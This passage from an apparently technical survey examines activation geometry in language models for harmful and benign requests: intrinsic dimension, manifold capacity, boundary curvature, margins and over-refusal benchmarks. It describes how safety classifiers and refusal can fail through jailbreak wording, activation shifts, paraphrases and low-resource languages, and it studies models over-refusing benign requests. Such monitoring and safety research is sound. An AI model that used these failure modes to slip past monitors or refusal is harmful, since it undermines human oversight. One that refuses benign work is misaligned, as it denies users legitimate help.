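Near-duplicate prompts can distort the estimate more. Suppose 5% of the prompts have one close copy each, so that $r_2$ is three times $r_1$ for them, and the average of $\log(r_2/r_1)$ for the rest is 0.05. The overall average rises to about 0.10 and the estimate falls from 20 to about 10. Discarding the largest ratios would fix this, but it wouldn't help with AdvBench, which has dozens of versions of the same request. Such a prompt's two nearest neighbours are probably versions of the same request, so the estimate would mostly describe variations in that request's wording.

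Sample size also changes the scale of the measurement, because adding points brings neighbours closer together. Facco and colleagues generated 50,000 points on a flat plane and added a little noise in 20 other directions. Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension of 2. In larger samples, neighbours were close enough for the noise to affect the distances between them, and the estimate rose. The researchers recommend repeating the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant.

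Di Noia and colleagues add that curvature can inflate the estimate at large scales, as noise does at small ones, so a dimension reported without its scale can mislead. Their method chooses a neighbourhood for each point by testing how far out the density stays constant. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) extends Two-NN to more distant neighbours. The resulting estimator, GRIDE, is less sensitive to noise but requires even density over a larger region.

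Studies of harmful requests often use a few hundred prompts, too few to sample a cloud with 20 or more dimensions densely. Facco and colleagues found that estimates of intrinsic dimension converge more slowly as the dimension rises. A comparison between harmful and benign clouds therefore needs the same number of prompts in each, and preferably estimates at several subsample sizes.

### The intrinsic dimension of a single prompt

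Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, treated the activations at all the tokens of a single prompt as a cloud of points and estimated that cloud's dimension at each layer. They used GRIDE with the ratio of each point's distances to its fourth and second nearest neighbours. Because the number of tokens is the sample size, they cut all 2,244 passages of general text to 1,024 tokens.

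In all four models tested, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the dimension peaked in the early to middle layers. Shuffling a passage's tokens raised the peak. Replacing words with random ones also raised the dimension in Llama, and the effect was visible when only 10% of the words changed. Passages that the models predicted less well, as measured by average token surprisal, tended to have higher dimensions. The measure therefore partly reflects how ordinary and coherent a text is.

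Viswanathan and colleagues report a typical dimension of around 40 for clouds with one activation per prompt, compared with around 10 for clouds of the tokens within a prompt. Shuffling lowers the peak dimension of the first kind of cloud but raises that of the second. In OPT-6.7B, the rank correlation between Two-NN dimension and surprisal was 0.69 within prompts, compared with 0.13 in earlier work on whole datasets. A statement about the "intrinsic dimension of a layer" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which cloud was measured.

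#### A classifier for malicious prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues then used the dimensions to detect malicious prompts. They estimated one dimension per layer of Llama 3 8B for each prompt, then fitted a logistic regression to these estimates. They drew 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign prompts, each 500 to 1,000 tokens long, from each of three collections. They trained on 80% of the prompts and tested on the rest. For comparison, they built a second classifier from the entropy of the next-token predictions decoded at each layer and ran two ready-made safety classifiers.

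| Collection | Intrinsic dimension | Entropy | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Jailbreak | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Attack | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

These figures are accuracies, and guessing would score 0.5. The comparison favours the two trained classifiers because they were trained on other prompts from the same collections, and the ready-made ones were not. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are also designed to detect policy violations, which the wording of a jailbreak may conceal.

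Prompt length is a concern because an estimate from 500 tokens can differ from one based on 1,000, even if the texts are otherwise alike. Viswanathan and colleagues repeated the test within narrower length ranges. The accuracies below are for the intrinsic-dimension classifier.

| Prompt length in tokens | Malicious | Jailbreak | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 200–300 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
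| 300–400 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 400–500 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 500–600 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Differences in length are unlikely to explain the accuracy on the malicious and attack collections, which was 0.97 even when all prompts had between 500 and 600 tokens. The evidence is weaker for the jailbreak collection, where accuracy was 0.92 in the original range but no higher than 0.68 in any narrow one, perhaps because malicious and benign prompts had different lengths within the wide range. But length doesn't explain why the entropy classifier's accuracy on this collection rose from 0.65 in the original range to between 0.88 and 0.98 in the narrow ones.

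The source of the prompts is a more serious problem for the attack collection. Its malicious half consists of jailbreaks, and its benign half is text from the Pile, a general training corpus. A classifier could do well on this collection by distinguishing instructions from articles and code. Surprisal raises the same concern in the other two collections, because a convoluted jailbreak may be less predictable than an ordinary request. A classifier that relies on this difference might miss a harmful request in plain language.

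The method also needs long prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues consider their estimates reliable for prompts of about 500 tokens or more, but most requests in AdvBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest are a single sentence.

### Manifold capacity

Intrinsic dimension is measured for each cloud separately, so it does not show where two clouds lie relative to each other. For example, two parallel sheets and two crossing sheets are all two-dimensional, but a plane can separate only the parallel pair.

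Manifold capacity measures separation directly, using random projections. A random projection replaces an activation's 4,096 coordinates with a smaller number of random mixtures of them, much as a shadow replaces three dimensions with two. The farther apart two clouds of activations are, the fewer dimensions a projection usually needs to keep them separable.

To find the capacity, a researcher picks a number of dimensions, draws many random projections of that size, and counts how often a hyperplane still separates every point of one cloud from every point of the other. The critical number $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions at which this happens at least half the time. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, define the capacity of $P$ clouds as $P/N_{\text{crit}}$, so for a harmful and a benign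 cloud it is

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{N_{\text{crit}}}.$$

If ten dimensions are enough half the time and nine are not, the capacity is 0.2.

By Cover's theorem, a few hundred activations in 4,096 dimensions are practically always linearly separable, so separating harmful from benign requests in the full space is weak evidence about their geometry. Capacity is useful because it tests separability in fewer dimensions, which can distinguish clouds of activations that are easy to separate from clouds that are separable only because the space is so large.

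Measured capacity still depends on the number of points per cloud. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) reports that capacity lies between $2/M$ and 2 for clouds of $M$ points. It reaches the upper limit when each cloud has shrunk to a single point, and the lower limit when points are assigned to clouds at random. With 50 prompts per class the lower limit is 0.04, so a measured capacity of 0.05 would be close to what random labels produce. With 500 prompts per class the lower limit is 0.004, and the same 0.05 would indicate a lot of structure. Cohen and colleagues therefore divided capacity by the lower limit when they compared layers.

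#### Radius, dimension and correlation

The theory behind capacity relates it to the shape of the clouds. In the version that Chou and colleagues use,

$$\alpha = \Psi \cdot \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}, \qquad N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{2D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})} \text{ for two clouds.}$$

The effective radius $R$ is the spread of a cloud relative to its centre's distance from the origin, adjusted for how the clouds' centres are arranged. The effective dimension $D$ is the number of directions in which the cloud spreads. The utility $\Psi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls when a cloud becomes more compact without becoming correspondingly easier to separate.

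With $D = 10$, $R = 1$ and $\Psi = 0.9$, the critical number is about 11. If nothing else changes, halving the radius lowers it to 4.4, and doubling the dimension raises it to 22.

$D$ differs from the dimension that Two-NN estimates because Two-NN gives every point the same weight, whereas $D$ and $R$ depend mainly on anchor points, the points that determine where a separating hyperplane can go. Anchor points resemble the support vectors of a support vector machine. A cloud could have a high intrinsic dimension but a low effective dimension if most of its variation were irrelevant to the separation.

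Correlations between clouds also affect capacity. If the centres lie in similar directions from the origin, the clouds are harder to separate under random labels, and capacity falls. If the clouds spread along the same axes, the effective dimension falls and capacity rises, although Cohen and colleagues found this effect was small in their networks.

### From image classes to language

The theory of manifold capacity started from the question of how many randomly labelled points a hyperplane can separate per dimension. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) replaced each point with a cloud of points, called a manifold. In neuroscience, a manifold might be all the responses of a group of neurons to pictures of one object. The review *Neural population geometry* (2021) describes the resulting capacity as the critical number of separable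 categories per neuron.

The original theory covered clouds with unrelated positions and orientations. Cohen and colleagues extended it to correlated clouds and applied it to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each cloud contained the activations for one class, such as giant pandas. In the network AlexNet, the clouds had more than 80 dimensions in the early layers but about 20 by the final feature layer, and their radius shrank from over 1.4 to 0.8. Capacity started near the lower bound for random points and ended about ten times higher.

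Two controls suggest that the gain in capacity came from learning. An untrained network with the same architecture showed very little improvement, and randomly reassigning images to classes in the trained network left capacity flat across layers. Most of the gain came from the fall in dimension. When the researchers kept each layer's measured dimension but held the radius at its starting value, the predicted capacity was still 55% to 90% of the full value.

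*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le and colleagues, 2020) first applied the method to transformers, including BERT and an early GPT model. Each cloud consisted of activations for the same word, part of speech or type of name. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, capacity generally rose from layer to layer. In the same model, capacity fell if the word was visible during extraction, because the input already identified the word and later layers mixed in information about its context.

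*The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses capacity to examine how a task-specific prefix reorganises a language model's activations. It defines a cloud's radius as the largest distance between any two of its points. This differs from the definition above, so radii from different papers are not always comparable.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* measured the capacity of activation clouds from desired and undesired answers to multiple-choice questions, some of them about safety. Capacity was moderately related to how well steering worked, while intrinsic dimension was only weakly related. However, the clouds differ in the answer given to a prompt, not in whether the request was harmful.

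### Predicting failures on new image classes

A measure of cloud shape would be most useful if it could predict failures before test data for them existed. Chou and colleagues tried this with image classifiers, training networks with several architectures on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and varying the learning rate, weight decay, random seed and optimiser. All the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly and scored between 88% and 95% on new images of the same classes.

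The researchers then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its activations for classes it had never seen, such as those in CIFAR-100. Networks with similar accuracy on the original task varied considerably in their results on the new classes. Across architectures and optimisers, networks whose original classes had a lower effective dimension and lower utility tended to do worse.

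This is a little surprising, because a lower dimension normally makes the original classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues suggest that such networks have over-specialised. A network that recognises cows partly by the grass around them can form compact clouds for its training classes, but grass helps little with unfamiliar classes.

They next compared two published sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 architectures. They predicted better transfer for the set with both a higher effective dimension and a higher utility, and made no prediction if the differences were within the measurement error. They tested the resulting predictions for 14 architectures on nine new datasets. The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

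The gap overstates how much the geometry helps, because the newer set always had the higher ImageNet accuracy and usually transferred worse. Choosing the older set every time would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67%, so the geometry added only seven correct predictions, all from one architecture, Wide ResNet. On the two largest vision transformers, it was right in only one and four comparisons out of nine each. Other measures of the clouds, such as the average distance within a class, scored between 62% and 76%, alone or in pairs, so this result is not specific to capacity theory. The CIFAR-10 experiments are better evidence because the researchers controlled how the networks differed.

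The relationship also depends on how the images change. When the new images showed the original classes corrupted by noise or fog, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

All of this evidence comes from images, and Chou and colleagues describe the extension to language as an open challenge. A direct analogue would measure the activation clouds for known categories of harm and predict how well a probe trained on a new category would work. Chou and colleagues trained a new classifier on the new classes, so this analogue would not cover the usual case for a safety monitor, in which a developer applies an existing probe to requests it was not trained on.

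### Perfect separation from task format

Clouds of activations can also have distinct shapes for reasons unrelated to their labels. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. They took 250 tasks of each type, drawing each type from a different benchmark, and recorded the model's activations at the last input token.

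At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out tasks. The Two-NN dimensions were 20.6 for deductive tasks, 28.5 for inductive and 33.6 for abductive. Each estimate is based on the 183 to 234 tasks of that type that the model answered correctly. The ideal standard errors are about 1.5 to 2.2, too small to explain the whole range from 20.6 to 33.6. By the study's measure of overlap, less than 1.5% of the points fell inside another type's cloud.

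But the benchmarks also differ in topic, vocabulary and layout. Two of them offer four possible answers and the third offers two. Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove everything in the activations that was linearly predictable from the source benchmark, the number of options and the response length. Probe accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

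That conclusion is too strong. Each type of reasoning came from one benchmark, so removing the benchmark's identity also removes the label. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent the three types. Another control result looks wrong. A classifier given only the number of options reportedly scored 33.3%, but it should reach about 67% because the number of options identifies every abductive task.

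The steering test avoids this problem because it removes nothing. Sahoo and colleagues shifted activations from one type's average towards another's and compared the effect with that of equally strong shifts in 20 random directions. The targeted shifts did not do significantly better (p = 0.286). This is some evidence that the separation doesn't control which way of reasoning the model uses, though a test with 20 random directions could easily miss a modest effect.

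Studies that pair AdvBench with Alpaca also take each label from a single source, so high capacity or a difference in intrinsic dimension between the harmful and benign clouds could come from the datasets' styles. No statistical correction can separate style from harm in such data. Matched pairs such as Schwarz's allow a better comparison.

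## How curved the boundary is and how close requests lie to it

Unlike manifold capacity, measures of curvature and distance can show whether a curved boundary would separate two clouds of activations better than a flat one, and how close a particular request is to the other side. Curvature and distance are related because a slight bend in the boundary can change which side a nearby request is on but doesn't affect a distant one.

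Curvature can refer to the boundary or to the surface on which the activations lie, and either can be curved while the other is flat. The Earth's surface is curved, but a flat plane through the equator separates northern cities from southern ones. A circle drawn on a flat sheet of paper is a curved boundary on a flat surface.

### Curvature of the boundary

Let $f(x)$ be positive for activations on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, so that the boundary is the set where $f(x) = 0$. For a probe, $f$ is its score. For the refusal boundary, $f$ could be the log-odds that the reply begins with a refusal. The gradient $\nabla f$ points straight across the boundary. If $t$ is a direction of length one that runs along the boundary, so that $\nabla f \cdot t = 0$, the normal curvature in that direction is

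$$\kappa(t) = \frac{t^\top H t}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ (the Hessian). The numerator is the second derivative of $f$ along $t$.

A circle of radius $R$ is a simple check because its curvature is known to be $1/R$. For $f = x^2 + y^2 - R^2$ at the point $(R, 0)$, the gradient has length $2R$ and the second derivative in the vertical direction is 2, so the computed curvature is $2/(2R) = 1/R$.

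Curvature determines how quickly a flat approximation goes wrong. A step of length $s$ along $t$ and a short move $h$ across the boundary together change $f$ by about $h \lVert \nabla f \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2} s^2\, t^\top H t$. To stay on the boundary this must be zero, so

$$|h| \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,|\kappa|\,s^2.$$

On a circle of radius 10, a step of 2 gives an error of about 0.202. Doubling the step roughly quadruples the error.

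The division by the gradient's length is easy to get wrong. Without it, the calculated curvature of the circle would be 2 whatever the radius. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) criticises a method that only projects the Hessian onto the tangent directions, because the boundary and the graph of $f$ have different normals. For a circle of radius 0.5, the boundary's curvature is 2, but the graph's curvature in the same direction is 1.41. The paper uses a formula for the boundary itself and checks it on a sphere.

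In 4,096 dimensions there are 4,095 independent directions along the boundary, and each can have a different curvature. The average curvature could be small even if the boundary bends strongly in the few directions along which requests vary. Curvature has units of one over length, so a value is hard to interpret without knowing the typical distance between activations.

No one seems to have published a measurement of this curvature for the harm boundary or the refusal boundary of a large language model. The formula could be applied, since software can differentiate a model's refusal log-odds with respect to an activation. A linear probe's boundary has zero curvature by construction. The existing evidence on curvature is indirect, and most of it concerns the surface on which activations lie.

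### Curvature of the surface that activations lie on

The usual test for curvature compares the distance between two activations along the surface with the straight-line distance between them. *HOLE* (2025) describes a common way to approximate the distance along the surface. The method links each activation to its $k$ nearest neighbours, gives each link its straight-line length, and finds the shortest path through the links. For opposite ends of a semicircle of radius $R$, the ratio of path length to straight-line distance is $\pi R / 2R$, about 1.57. For densely sampled points on a flat surface, it is close to 1.

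The ratio depends on $k$, the number of neighbours linked to each point. *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (2026), which does not study harmful requests, reports an average ratio of 2.36 for one model with $k = 10$ and 1.82 with $k = 30$. The ratio falls because more links allow more direct routes across the same surface. The values were nearly the same for three other models.

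A ratio of path length to straight-line distance well above 1 doesn't prove that the surface is curved. In a flat cloud with many dimensions, random points are all about equally far apart, so a path with one stop is about twice as long as the straight line. A fair baseline would be the same ratio calculated on an equally large sample from a flat cloud with the same covariance.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders instead of neighbour graphs. They trained the autoencoders to compress activations into short codes and reconstruct them, then used the decoders to measure path lengths along the surface. They sampled 500 pairs of activations for each of four concepts, including power-seeking and self-awareness, and found that the ratio of path length to straight-line distance differed from 1 and varied by concept. They took this as evidence against flat geometry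 and as a reason to steer along curved paths.

However, the paper defines the ratio as a path length in activation space divided by the straight-line distance between two codes, and these have different units. A decoder that tripled every code would give a ratio of 3 even though the surface is flat. The method also lengthens paths by design where the autoencoders are uncertain, so sparse data can raise the ratio. None of the four concepts was harm or refusal.

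On a small scale, the surface may be nearly flat. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a flat plane to each activation's nearest neighbours and found that the variance left over was on the order of $10^{-5}$ in all layers. The surface could still curve over longer distances. The result is also weaker evidence of flatness if the plane has nearly as many dimensions as there are neighbours, because such a plane would fit almost any points.

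*PersonaManifold* (2026) tested whether curvature is related to behaviour. Distance along a curved path matched the similarity between personas' behaviour 5.1 to 6.1 percentage points better than straight-line distance did. But 2 to 2.5 of those points came from allowing for unequal spread along different axes, a linear rescaling of the space. The gain was 11 to 12 points for the quarter of persona pairs whose paths deviated most from a straight line. This is reasonable evidence that the curved geometry is relevant to personas, but it doesn't show whether the boundary between harmful and benign requests is curved.

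### The gain from a nonlinear probe

A cheap way to look for curvature in the boundary itself is to train a linear probe and a nonlinear one on the same activations and compare them on held-out prompts:

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{nonlinear}} - A_{\text{linear}},$$

where $A$ is a measure such as AUROC. If a curved boundary separates the classes better than any flat one, the gain should be positive. The gain doesn't say how sharply the boundary bends or in which directions.

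A gain near zero may mean that the best boundary is flat, that the nonlinear probe had too few examples to learn the curve, or that the linear probe is close to the maximum AUROC. If the linear probe's AUROC is 0.99, the gain can't exceed 0.01, so TPR at 1% FPR would be more informative. A positive gain can also be misleading if the researcher tuned only the nonlinear probe carefully.

Schwarz's linear and nonlinear classifiers for matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests all had AUROCs between 0.980 and 0.995. A flat boundary therefore separated these requests nearly as well as a curved one, with an AUROC at most 0.015 lower.

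*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) offers a less direct comparison, between a logistic classifier that used only ten directions and OMNIGuard, a classifier with more capacity. The logistic classifier was competitive or better on prompts in languages with little training data. But OMNIGuard also averages activations over the whole prompt and selects its own layer, so the difference in performance doesn't reflect only the gain from nonlinearity.

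### Clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (2025), Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues argued from plots that refusal is nonlinear. They ran harmful instructions from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca through six chat models with up to 3.2 billion parameters and recorded the last-token activations. They reduced the dimensionality of these activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and with t-SNE and UMAP, two nonlinear methods that arrange points on a plot so that neighbours stay close together.

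Hildebrandt and colleagues scored the separation in each plot with the generalized discrimination value (GDV). It rescales every coordinate to the same spread, then subtracts the average distance between classes from the average distance within them. A value of 0 means complete overlap, and −1 means compact, widely separated clusters. Each model's best score was between −0.40 and −0.51 with PCA, −0.60 and −0.73 with t-SNE, and −0.65 and −0.89 with UMAP. They concluded that refusal has a nonlinear structure that linear methods miss.

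The conclusion doesn't follow, because PCA is a poor test of linear separability. Gao and colleagues' plots showed that the directions of greatest variance may not include the one that separates the classes. Training a linear probe would search all directions, but Hildebrandt and colleagues didn't train one. Two groups of points that a flat boundary separates perfectly can also form two tight clusters under UMAP, so such clusters are not evidence of a curved boundary.

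The GDV also puts PCA at a disadvantage. Suppose a two-dimensional plot has one tight cluster on the left and another on the right. The vertical coordinate contains only the scatter within the clusters, and rescaling stretches that scatter until it is as wide as the gap between them. If the scatter is normally distributed, the GDV is about −0.45. If we turn the same plot by 45°, both coordinates separate the clusters and the GDV is close to −1.

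PCA always produces uncorrelated axes, so two tight clusters of equal size stay in the first arrangement. t-SNE and UMAP don't have this constraint. If Hildebrandt and colleagues computed the scores from two-dimensional projections like those they plotted, the PCA values of around −0.45 are about what perfectly separable classes would produce.

They also saw smaller clusters among the harmful instructions and suggested that these might correspond to finer features of harm. But AdvBench contains many versions of the same request, which could be enough to produce such clusters. In the smallest Qwen model, PCA separated the classes best at the first of 24 layers, where the separation more likely reflects differences in wording than refusal.

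Even an accurate t-SNE or UMAP plot wouldn't provide a boundary to measure. Raval and colleagues point out that both methods find positions for a fixed set of points and would have to run again to place a new one. Neither method defines a function from activations to the plot, so there is no $f$ to differentiate. Gao and colleagues avoided t-SNE because it preserves local structure but distorts the overall layout.

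### Margins

The margin of an activation is its distance to the boundary. For a linear probe it is $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$. For a curved boundary, a first estimate is

$$m(x) \approx \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert}.$$

For the circle of radius 10, a point 9 units from the centre has an estimated margin of 19/18, or about 1.06, and a true margin of 1. Researchers often give the margin a sign to show which side of the boundary the activation is on.

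Activation vectors usually get longer with depth, so raw margins from different layers or models are not comparable. Dividing each margin by the standard deviation of the scores along the same direction mostly corrects for this.

*Geometry-Lite* (2026) computes a margin at every layer from the last token of the prompt, using three reference geometries: the class averages, the nearest labelled neighbours and a trained linear boundary. The neighbour-based margin doesn't assume a flat boundary, so requests where it conflicts with the linear margin would be a good place to look for curvature.

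A request's margin from a probe does not directly measure how close the request is to the refusal boundary. The model may only just refuse a request that lies far on the harmful side of the probe boundary.

### Random shifts

Gao and colleagues estimated the distance to the refusal boundary by changing activations and observing the model's behaviour. They moved the activations of harmful prompts in Vicuna-7B by a distance $r$ in a random direction at one layer:

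$$a \leftarrow a + r\,\hat{u}.$$

With no shift, the model resisted more than 99% of the harmful prompts. This rate fell as $r$ grew, dropping sharply over a fairly narrow range, such as 10 to 20 units at layer 0. The paper calls the radius where the rate falls fastest the "most vulnerable distance" and reports that this distance increases with depth. The paper interprets the increase as a safety boundary that expands in later layers, but it measures $r$ in raw units. If activations are longer in later layers, the same relative shift requires a larger $r$.

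A random-shift radius is also much larger than a margin. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ across the boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and every harmful activation has margin $m$. The share that stays on the refusing side is then about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m\sqrt{d}}{r}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This falls fastest at $r = m\sqrt{d/2}$, which is about $45m$ for $d = 4{,}096$. A most vulnerable distance of 15 would therefore correspond to a margin of only 0.33. A model can tolerate large random shifts and still be sensitive to a small one in the right direction.

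The formula suggests a way to test whether the boundary is flat. Half of all random directions point away from a flat boundary, so random shifts could never move more than half of the activations across it. If the refusal rate fell well below half, the boundary could not be flat. Gao and colleagues argue that harmful activations lie within a closed boundary rather than on one side of a flat one. But a large shift may also lower the refusal rate by garbling the model's replies, so the test would need to exclude garbled replies.

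### The decision potential surface

Another approach measures closeness from the probabilities of a model's replies and doesn't use activations. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, treat every possible reply as a separate class. A prompt is on the boundary if its two most likely replies, $y_1$ and $y_2$, are equally probable. They define the decision potential of a prompt as

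$$\Phi_f(x) = \big(\log P(y_1 \mid x) - \log P(y_2 \mid x)\big)^2,$$

which is zero exactly on the boundary. (This $\Phi_f$ is unrelated to the normal distribution above.) If the two replies have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the potential is $(\log 2)^2$, or 0.48. The values for all prompts form the decision potential surface.

Finding the top two replies exactly is impossible in practice because an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model has more than $10^{169{,}000}$ possible outputs. Liang and colleagues instead sample $K$ replies and compare the two most probable ones in the sample. They prove that, under certain conditions, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many samples.

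In tests that used 20,000 samples as the reference, 10,000 samples kept the error below 64 with 90% confidence. This guarantee is loose because, for a prompt exactly on the boundary, an error of 64 would make one reply look about 3,000 times as likely as the other.

For refusal, the main limitation is how the boundary is defined. Two refusals that differ by a word count as different classes, so a prompt can have a potential of zero even if the model is certain to refuse. Liang and colleagues report that safety-trained models have a smoother and flatter surface on AdvBench prompts than the same models before that training, but this flatness describes the surface's height, not the boundary's curvature. They also interpret low-potential regions as strongly favouring refusal, although low potential only means that the top two replies are about equally likely.

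A version for refusal would add up the probabilities of all refusals and all answers and use

$$f(x) = \log P(\text{refuse} \mid x) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid x).$$

This quantity is zero where the model refuses half the time, which matches the definition of the refusal boundary needed for reasoning models. It is also easier to estimate, because a researcher only has to sample replies and count refusals.

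### Whether over-refused requests lie near the boundary

If a model refuses a benign request, the request's activation is by definition on the refusing side of the refusal boundary. A common explanation of over-refusal is that such requests are only slightly past the boundary. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, using plots and a method for selecting prompts called RASS.

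Pan and colleagues took last-token activations from the final layer and used PCA to plot them in two dimensions. The hard prompts from OR-Bench often fell between the harmful and benign clusters. The researchers did not measure distances in the full space, where points that look close in the plot can be far apart along the dimensions PCA discards.

RASS starts with harmful prompts and has a language model rewrite them as harmless ones that still sound alarming. It then computes the direction from the average harmful prompt to the average of 120 harmless prompts that several models refuse. It selects the rewritten prompts whose shift from the original best aligns with this direction. The resulting benchmark, MORBench, has 8,400 prompts in seven languages. The table compares refusal rates on MORBench's English prompts with refusal rates on the pool RASS selected them from.

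| Model | Unselected pool | MORBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0% | 61.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.7% | 32.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.6% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 1.5% | 4.3% |

The method clearly finds prompts that Llama 2 refuses, but the effect on the other models is small in absolute terms. The effect is also largely confined to English. Llama 2 7B refused 16% of the Japanese prompts and only 1% of the Italian ones.

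These results are weak evidence of how close prompts lie to the boundary. RASS builds its direction from prompts that models already refuse, so the selected prompts may merely resemble those in topic or wording. Also, the score is a cosine, which measures the direction of a shift but not its length, so two prompts with the same score could be at very different distances from the boundary.

If RASS prompts lie near the boundary, training on them should correct it better than training on random prompts. Preference training with RASS prompts lowered Llama 2's refusal rate on MORBench from 32.6% to 31.8%, compared with 32.3% for randomly chosen prompts. Qwen2.5's rate fell from 25.4% to 23.9% with RASS prompts and to 24.7% with random ones. These differences are in the predicted direction but too small to support much of a conclusion.

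In Schwarz's matched pairs, some harmless requests scored higher than harmful ones from other pairs, which is a reason to doubt that wrongly refused requests always lie just past the boundary. Those results concern a probe boundary, but they show that a harmless request can lie well inside the region that a classifier associates with harm. To settle the question for refusal, a researcher could compare $|f|/\lVert \nabla f \rVert$ for refused benign prompts and harmful ones.

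### Paraphrases that change the outcome

Suppose a model answers one wording of a request and refuses another, and the outcome depends only on a single activation for each wording. If the two activations are a distance $D$ apart, the straight line between them crosses the refusal boundary, so at least one of them lies within $D/2$ of the boundary. In practice the outcome also depends on activations at other tokens, so this limit is only approximate, but calculating it doesn't require an estimate of the boundary's shape.

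Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied such reversals in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* They took 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar collections and generated five paraphrases of each. After filtering for similarity, different wording and safety scores, they had about 10,000 prompts, which they ran through nine models. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B.

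For each prompt a model refused, Anonto and colleagues found the five most similar prompts that the model answered and computed a "confusion" score from differences in token embeddings, token probabilities and perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to the model). The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts that scored at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but the confusion rate was 40.9% for Mistral and 0.4% for Qwen. The researchers conclude that models with the same refusal rate can differ greatly in how consistent their refusals are.

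The score is hard to interpret this way because it rises as the two prompts become less alike. If a model refused one prompt and answered a nearly identical one, the score would be low even though the contradiction is obvious. The answered neighbours can also come from anywhere in the dataset, so they may not be paraphrases of the refused prompt.

A simpler statistic would be the share of paraphrase groups in which the model refuses some versions and answers others. The paper doesn't report this share, and the refusal counts don't determine it. Mistral's 499 refusals could be spread across 499 different groups, about a quarter of the total, or concentrated in about 84 groups of six, with almost no group containing both refusals and answers.

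The results for subsets of prompts are slightly more direct. Among paraphrases that were close in meaning but used different words, Mistral refused 9.8% of those with high risk scores and 6.4% of those with low ones. This fits the idea that alarming wording can push a request across the boundary, but these are only about 18 and 11 refusals. The similarity filter was also fairly loose, with a minimum cosine of 0.60 between sentence embeddings, so some paraphrases may have changed the request's meaning.

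### Margins in low-resource languages

Models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages that are rare in their training data. Aziz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on English prompts and their machine translations into 22 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones, such as Amharic and Khmer. The lowest rate was 4.4%, for Qwen in Amharic.

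The models could have failed to recognise the harm in these languages, or recognised it without refusing. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues computed a harm direction from the high-resource languages and scored the other prompts along it. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer of them reached the range where models usually refuse.

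AUROC can stay high in this situation because it depends only on the order of the scores within a language. Suppose benign scores have a mean of 0, harmful scores have a mean of 3, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses requests that score above 1.5. It refuses 93% of harmful requests. If both means drop by 1.5, the AUROC is still 0.983, but the model refuses only 50% of harmful requests.

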